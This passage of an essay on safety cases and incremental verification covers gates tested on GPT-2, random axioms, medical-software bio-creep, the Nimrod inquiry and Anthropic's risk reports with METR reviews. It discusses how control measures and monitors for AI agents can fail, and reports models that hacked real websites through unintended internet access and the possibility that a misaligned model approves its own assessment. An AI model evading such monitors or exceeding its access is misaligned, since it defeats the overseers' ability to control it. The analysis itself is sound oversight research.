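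Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, counting a change as safe if the model did not become much worse at predicting text. Scrivens estimated the factor from tests in 100 random directions and multiplied it by five for caution. All 50 changes tested within the permitted distance were safe, but a change in an untested direction could break the limit. If the factor is too low, the gate may accept unsafe changes from the first step. An error budget must therefore include a share for mistakes in the trusted base.

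Accepting half a million changes also does not mean the system has improved much, since in the example above all of them lie within 0.2 of the starting point. If the system moves 0.15, the original argument covers only further changes smaller than 0.05, which are still within the original limit. To go further, somebody has to verify the new system and measure its margin again. For a network the size of a 7-billion-parameter model, Scrivens calculates that the permitted distance allows only about two training steps.

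### Buying random axioms

We can also use an error budget to add new axioms in logic. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) describes a procedure that starts with PA and an error budget ε. If PA proves that at most a fraction δ of the members of a finite set lack some property, we can subtract δ from the budget, pick a member at random and add the axiom that it has the property. For example, we can toss a coin n times and add the axiom that the resulting string has complexity at least n − 1000. This axiom is false with probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so we could add a huge number of such axioms without exceeding the budget.

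The chance that the resulting theory contains any false statement is at most ε. By Chaitin's theorem, PA cannot prove these axioms about complexity if n is large enough, so adding them makes the theory stronger.

But random axioms don't help us prove a statement chosen in advance. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that if this method has more than an ε chance of proving a particular statement φ, PA already proves φ. Suppose PA proves that at most 1% of the members of a finite set lack some property. We pick a member at random and add the axiom that it has the property. If more than 1% of the possible choices would let us prove φ, PA can combine those proofs to show that φ is true if even one of the members chosen has the property. At least one must, because at most 1% of all members lack it, so PA proves φ without the random axiom. The same reasoning covers a series of random axioms whose error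 probabilities add up to at most ε. Random axioms therefore give us at most an ε chance of proving PA's consistency.

Carefully chosen axioms of the same kind are much more powerful. Suppose that for each n we take the alphabetically first string of length n with complexity at least n, and add that bound on its complexity as an axiom. The resulting theory proves every true statement of the form "all numbers have P" for a checkable property P. But no program can find all these strings, so, as with the digits of Ω, the extra power comes from information that someone has to supply.

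Random axioms can still make proofs much shorter. The argument above replaces a random axiom by combining separate proofs for the many possible choices, of which there may be exponentially many. Bienvenu and colleagues show that no method can always avoid this exponential growth unless NP equals PSPACE, which most researchers think is false. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers all have certificates of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time.

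The proof uses the interactive proofs described earlier, in which a verifier compares two polynomials at a random number r. The statement "if the polynomials agree at r, they agree everywhere" is true for almost every r, so we can add it as a random axiom with little risk of error. A series of these axioms turns the verifier's exchange with the prover into a short proof. If PA always had an ordinary proof of similar length, that proof would be a short certificate, and every problem in PSPACE would be in NP.

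## Safety cases that are revised with each version of a system

A statistical gate compares two versions of a system on a score that people chose in advance. The decision to deploy a new AI system usually rests on more varied evidence, such as test results, monitoring records and facts about who can switch the system off. Developers can combine this evidence in a safety case. Revising the case for a new version is an extension step, because the parts developers carry over join the new case's trusted base.

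### A small safety case

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to maintain the software that holds its customers' records. The top claim of its safety case is that the agent will not permanently destroy any records. Three sub-claims support it:

1. The agent cannot reach the records directly. The company has restricted the agent's account, and the agent failed in all 500 attempts to get around the restrictions.
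2. Engineers read every change the agent makes to the software and stop any that would destroy records. In a test, they caught all 300 destructive changes that a colleague had planted.
3. The company can restore lost records from backups, which it practises every month.

The case also needs an argument from the sub-claims to the top claim. Here the argument is that the agent can destroy records only directly or through a change to the software, and that the backups cover anything the engineers miss.

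A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the case. One defeater is that the engineers knew about the test, so they may have read more carefully than usual. The company can answer it by planting changes without warning. Another is that one bad change might destroy both the records and the backups, which would get past two safeguards at once. The company can answer that by storing the backups where the software cannot alter them.

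The safety case is still far from a proof. After its engineers catch 300 planted changes in a row, the company can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1% of changes like those, but the agent's own mistakes may be different from the planted ones.

### Revising the case for version 2

Version 2 of the agent works unattended for days and writes ten times as many changes. The engineers cannot read them all, so a second AI model now reads every change and passes only the suspicious ones to an engineer.

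| Part of the case | What version 2 requires |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on the agent's account | Carry over, if nobody has altered them |
| 500 failed attempts to get around them | New attempts, because version 2 may be better at finding flaws |
| Backup drills | Carry over |
| Answer to the defeater about backups | Carry over, after a check that the software still cannot alter them |
| 300 planted changes | A new test, with changes like those version 2 writes |
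| Rule for accepting a change | A new argument, because "an engineer approved it" has become "the AI reviewer did not flag it" |

Facts about the agent's surroundings can carry over to a new version if the surroundings stay the same, but evidence about its abilities and habits has to be new. For the last row, repeating the old test would not show that the AI reviewer catches destructive changes, because that test measured how well engineers catch them. Milawa's users have to prove a fidelity claim before they switch to a new checker, but the company can only test its reviewer on a sample.

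Someone also has to decide what goes in the right-hand column. If the team that built version 2 decides, it can save itself a lot of work by calling a change minor.

### Arguing afresh and arguing "no worse than the last version"

The company could make a new argument, supporting each sub-claim with evidence about version 2. Or it could argue that version 1 was safe enough and that version 2 is no worse. The comparison is often much easier to test. For example, giving both versions the same tasks and counting their mistakes is easier than measuring how often an agent will destroy records over a year of use.

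However, a comparison inherits every mistake in the case for version 1. If that case overlooked a way for contractors to switch off the backups, version 2 can have the same weakness and still count as "no worse". A comparison on old tasks also misses dangers that come from new abilities.

Small losses can also add up from version to version, until the risk of losing records exceeds the company's limit even though every comparison succeeded.

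Writing a new safety case from scratch for each version prevents this kind of drift as long as the limit stays fixed. It is less effective against oversights, because people who reuse the same template and tests may miss the same things again.

### Defeaters in Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter way to write safety cases in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They had seen conventional cases work well for traditional safety-critical systems but poorly for machine learning systems. They want each step of the argument to be deductive wherever possible, so that the conclusion must be true if the sub-claims are. They also require writers to search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and to record how they dealt with each one.

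Deductive steps require authors to state their assumptions. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists "side claims" among the building blocks of an Assurance 2.0 case. In the example, one side claim would be that the agent has no third way to destroy records. A new version can make such an assumption false without anyone noticing, for instance if version 2 can persuade an employee to delete the records.

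*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes three perspectives on a case in Assurance 2.0. The positive perspective is the argument for the top claim. The negative perspective is the search for defeaters and the attempt to resolve them. The residual perspective covers unresolved defeaters, which decision-makers must knowingly accept before they can approve the case.

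*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim in the case is that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day, and a defeater casts doubt on the evidence for it. The developers can defeat the defeater, reduce its effect, or accept it as a residual doubt. As an illustration, the paper supposes that the only remaining doubt is a minor one about how quickly monitoring detects attacks, not whether it detects them.

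A residual doubt that is minor for one version can be serious for the next, even if the evidence stays the same. For example, a delay of two days might matter little if the model can help only with attacks that take weeks, but it could be disastrous if the model's successor can help someone finish an attack in an hour. Developers therefore have to reconsider, with each version, the doubts they accepted and the defeaters they thought they had resolved.

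Some engineers measure confidence by counting defeaters, writing 18|20 if they have resolved 18 out of 20. The count doesn't reflect how much each defeater matters or how thoroughly the team searched for them. A team that thought of three objections and answered them all scores 3|3, which looks better than 18|20 but may only mean that the team stopped looking. Assurance 2.0 does not set a pass mark. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* leaves practitioners to propose thresholds for each system, so the people who want approval may also set the standard for it.

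### Indicators that trigger a revision

A safety case can also become outdated between versions, as people use the system in new ways. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed linking parts of the argument to measurements from the running system. Engineers identify where the case is uncertain, monitor those points, analyse the data and respond, following update rules they wrote in advance. A rule might mark a claim for review when an assumption behind it fails.

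*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea. Its system attaches indicators with thresholds to the claims in a case. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the software identifies the claims that depend on it, and people decide how to revise them. The paper's example is a case about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

In the customer records example, an engineer could read 100 changes a week, chosen at random from those the AI reviewer did not flag. Finding a single destructive change would reopen the second sub-claim. If one in 200 of the unflagged changes were destructive, the engineer would have about a 39% chance of finding one in the first week and an 87% chance within four weeks. By then the agent might have made thousands of changes, so the indicator limits how long the company relies on a false claim but does not prevent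 the claim from being false.

Thresholds and update rules can serve as a fixed check on a changing system only if the developers cannot relax them when an indicator sets off an alarm. The indicator must also keep measuring what it was chosen to measure. In the training run where Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning, an indicator based on that reasoning would have improved as the model got worse.

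### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug-trial statisticians use the term "bio-creep" for the gradual decline that can occur when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same problem for diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating.

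Each version was scored on its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it was better on one measure and at most five percentage points worse on the other. In one simulation, each update the manufacturer proposed lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell. Each update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but after two updates both measures had fallen by 1.25 points.

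In a second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and better. The table shows the final sensitivity, averaged over 50 runs, under three approval rules.

| An update had to be acceptable compared with | Worsening proposals (start: 78.8%) | Rising and falling proposals (start: 69.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
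| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each new version only with the previous one let the software lose about seven points over roughly nine updates in the first simulation. Comparing only with the first version prevented that loss but failed in the second simulation, because once the software had improved, it could lose much of the gain and still beat the original. Comparing with every approved version worked in both simulations.

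The third rule also had an error budget, which limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. The budget refills as old tests drop out of the window, so the total number of bad approvals over an endless run has no limit. Feng and colleagues found that their rules could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest that experts carry out a full analysis every couple of years and let an automatic rule approve updates in between.

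In a simulation where each proposal was four points better than the current version, the cautious third rule ended with almost the same accuracy as the first, but its average sensitivity along the way was slightly lower, at 75.3% compared with 77.1%. A changing environment was a bigger problem. When the proposals were worse on average but temporarily looked better, the third rule's average specificity was 68.7%, while never updating would have given 71.1%.

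### Who may change the rules for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to approve only "locked" algorithms, so a manufacturer needed a new review for later updates. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers describe planned changes in advance, with a protocol for testing them. Feng and colleagues noted that the proposal did not specify what the protocol should contain.

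In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans, now called predetermined change control plans. Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, a plan should include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new review, but it generally needs one to change the plan itself.

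Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If that older device has a change control plan, the 2022 law also requires the comparison to use the version that the FDA reviewed, not one that its maker has since updated under the plan. This guards against changes building up from one device to the next. Each plan therefore allows changes within limits that an outside body has set, starting from a version that the body has examined.

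### The Nimrod safety case

An outside check does little good if nobody carries it out properly. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review*, the 2009 report of the inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely reached a very hot pipe.

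The danger had grown through several versions of the aircraft. The original 1960s design already had a hot-air duct close to fuel. Engineers added another hot duct in the 1970s, and in the 1980s they added mid-air refuelling equipment, which created new ways for fuel to escape.

The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared a safety case between 2001 and 2005 that should have found this combination. Haddon-Cave concluded that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so had treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. The defence company QinetiQ, which was meant to be an independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE Systems' reports.

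Thirty years of flying gave evidence of how often accidents had happened, but it could not rule out a rare combination of a leak and a hot pipe. Much of that evidence also came from before the aircraft had all the equipment that made the combination dangerous. A safety case that starts from the safety of earlier versions can make the same mistake of relying too heavily on a past record.

### Anthropic's risk reports

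AI companies have only recently begun to publish documents that resemble safety cases for their models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. The *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that Anthropic also applied this conclusion to future models within a stated scope. This works much like a change control plan, except that Anthropic wrote the scope itself.

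In February 2026 Anthropic published a broader risk report and said it expected to issue a new one every three to six months. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

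METR still accepted the conclusion, because further evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. Evidence from use is stronger here than it was for the Nimrod, since people who could automate a whole field of research would probably notice. But this evidence is available only after release and does not apply to a more capable successor.

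Reviewers have to keep up with revised reports as well as new model versions. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a separate report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, and committed to publishing an updated review if the public version changed in any way that affected its opinion.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines old and new evidence. It gives four arguments for one of its main claims, that unknown, severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely. The first relies on experience with earlier Anthropic models, so it carries over from one version to the next. The others draw on experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained the new models, and tests of those models.

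The August report also shows why carried-over claims need rechecking. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that Anthropic discovered that filters against bioweapons questions had been off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic then downgraded its February verdict. If it had argued only that its safeguards were no worse than before, it could have passed its own test without discovering that the filters were off.

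Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also questions whether Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved. He points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed this only during a large review of past tests, which it began after events at OpenAI. This doubt is a defeater for every claim that relies on Anthropic's monitoring.

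### When the developer also writes the thresholds

Anthropic judges its models by its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it can amend. Four versions of the policy took effect between February 24 and May 26, 2026, the last of which revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A fifth, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8. The August report lists new thresholds for these weapons and for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Readers who compare its verdicts with February's are therefore comparing different models under different rules. They could separate the effect of the new models from that of the new rules if Anthropic applied both the old and the new thresholds to the same models.

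A developer may have good reasons to change its rules. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it will not keep. Mowshowitz accepts that nobody will adopt strict rules if they can never be relaxed. But he wants a much higher bar for changing them, especially when a company is about to cross a threshold.

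Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, request an outside review of a risk report. The trust must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Mowshowitz notes that the trust did not request a review of the August report.

### METR's finding on acceleration

The dispute over the August report was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the July policy sets a two-part threshold. It is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

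This threshold has the advantage of a fixed reference point. If progress sped up by 30% from each report to the next, it would be 2.2 times as fast after three such increases, although no comparison with the previous report would show a doubling.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

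METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised them.

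When estimates are this uncertain, the verdict depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Under Feng and colleagues' approval rules, the manufacturer must show that an update is acceptable, so uncertainty counts against approval. In the August report, Anthropic treated an estimate of just under two as a sign that it had not reached two, so uncertainty favoured continuing. On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

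### How independent the outside reviews are

The terms of METR's reviews differed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. For the November study, Anthropic provided extensive internal data and interviews, and METR kept control of its conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up their work.

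Outsiders can therefore read METR's verdict but cannot fully check it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the evidence. The reviews also take time. The August report covered the situation up to July 15, and METR published its review of the section on automated research 113 days later. If AI keeps shortening the time between models, a review may appear after the company has started using the next model.

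Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). In a voluntary agreement with the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

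A legal duty makes it harder for a developer to cancel an inconvenient review. The value of an audit also depends on the standard the auditor applies. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own policy would not object if the company relaxed the policy and then followed it. An auditor who applies a standard that the company cannot change would act more like the FDA.

### Handing the next check to AI

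Human auditors may eventually be unable to follow the work they are supposed to check. Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025) considers when developers could leave safety work to AI agents. In his view, people can hand the problem of making vastly superhuman systems safe to agents that are at least as capable at this work as the researchers they replace, and that people have good reason to trust. The agents must stay trustworthy until they have finished, even if they train more capable successors along the way.

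This is another "no worse" argument, but it compares the agents with human researchers instead of the previous version. The comparison is easiest at the first handover, when people can still judge much of the agents' work. At later handovers, one generation of agents would have to approve the next, and people might no longer understand the evidence well enough to compare either generation with themselves. Any mistake in the first comparison could then carry over to later handovers, much as a faulty first level in Milawa would undermine every later switch.

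AI already does some of this work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and trained models to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as privacy violations. Claude improved results on public benchmarks for all ten without making the models less capable. These benchmarks let people judge the work by a standard that Claude had not written. But they cover failures that researchers already know how to measure, and Anthropic acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research is enormously challenging.

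Claude also reviewed the August risk assessment, and Anthropic printed its comments in the report. According to Mowshowitz, Claude shared his concern that Anthropic knows what its alignment tests measure, and so may improve the test results more than the models. People can examine an objection like this whether or not they trust the model that raised it. Claude's approval is harder to use as evidence, because a misaligned model might also approve the assessment.
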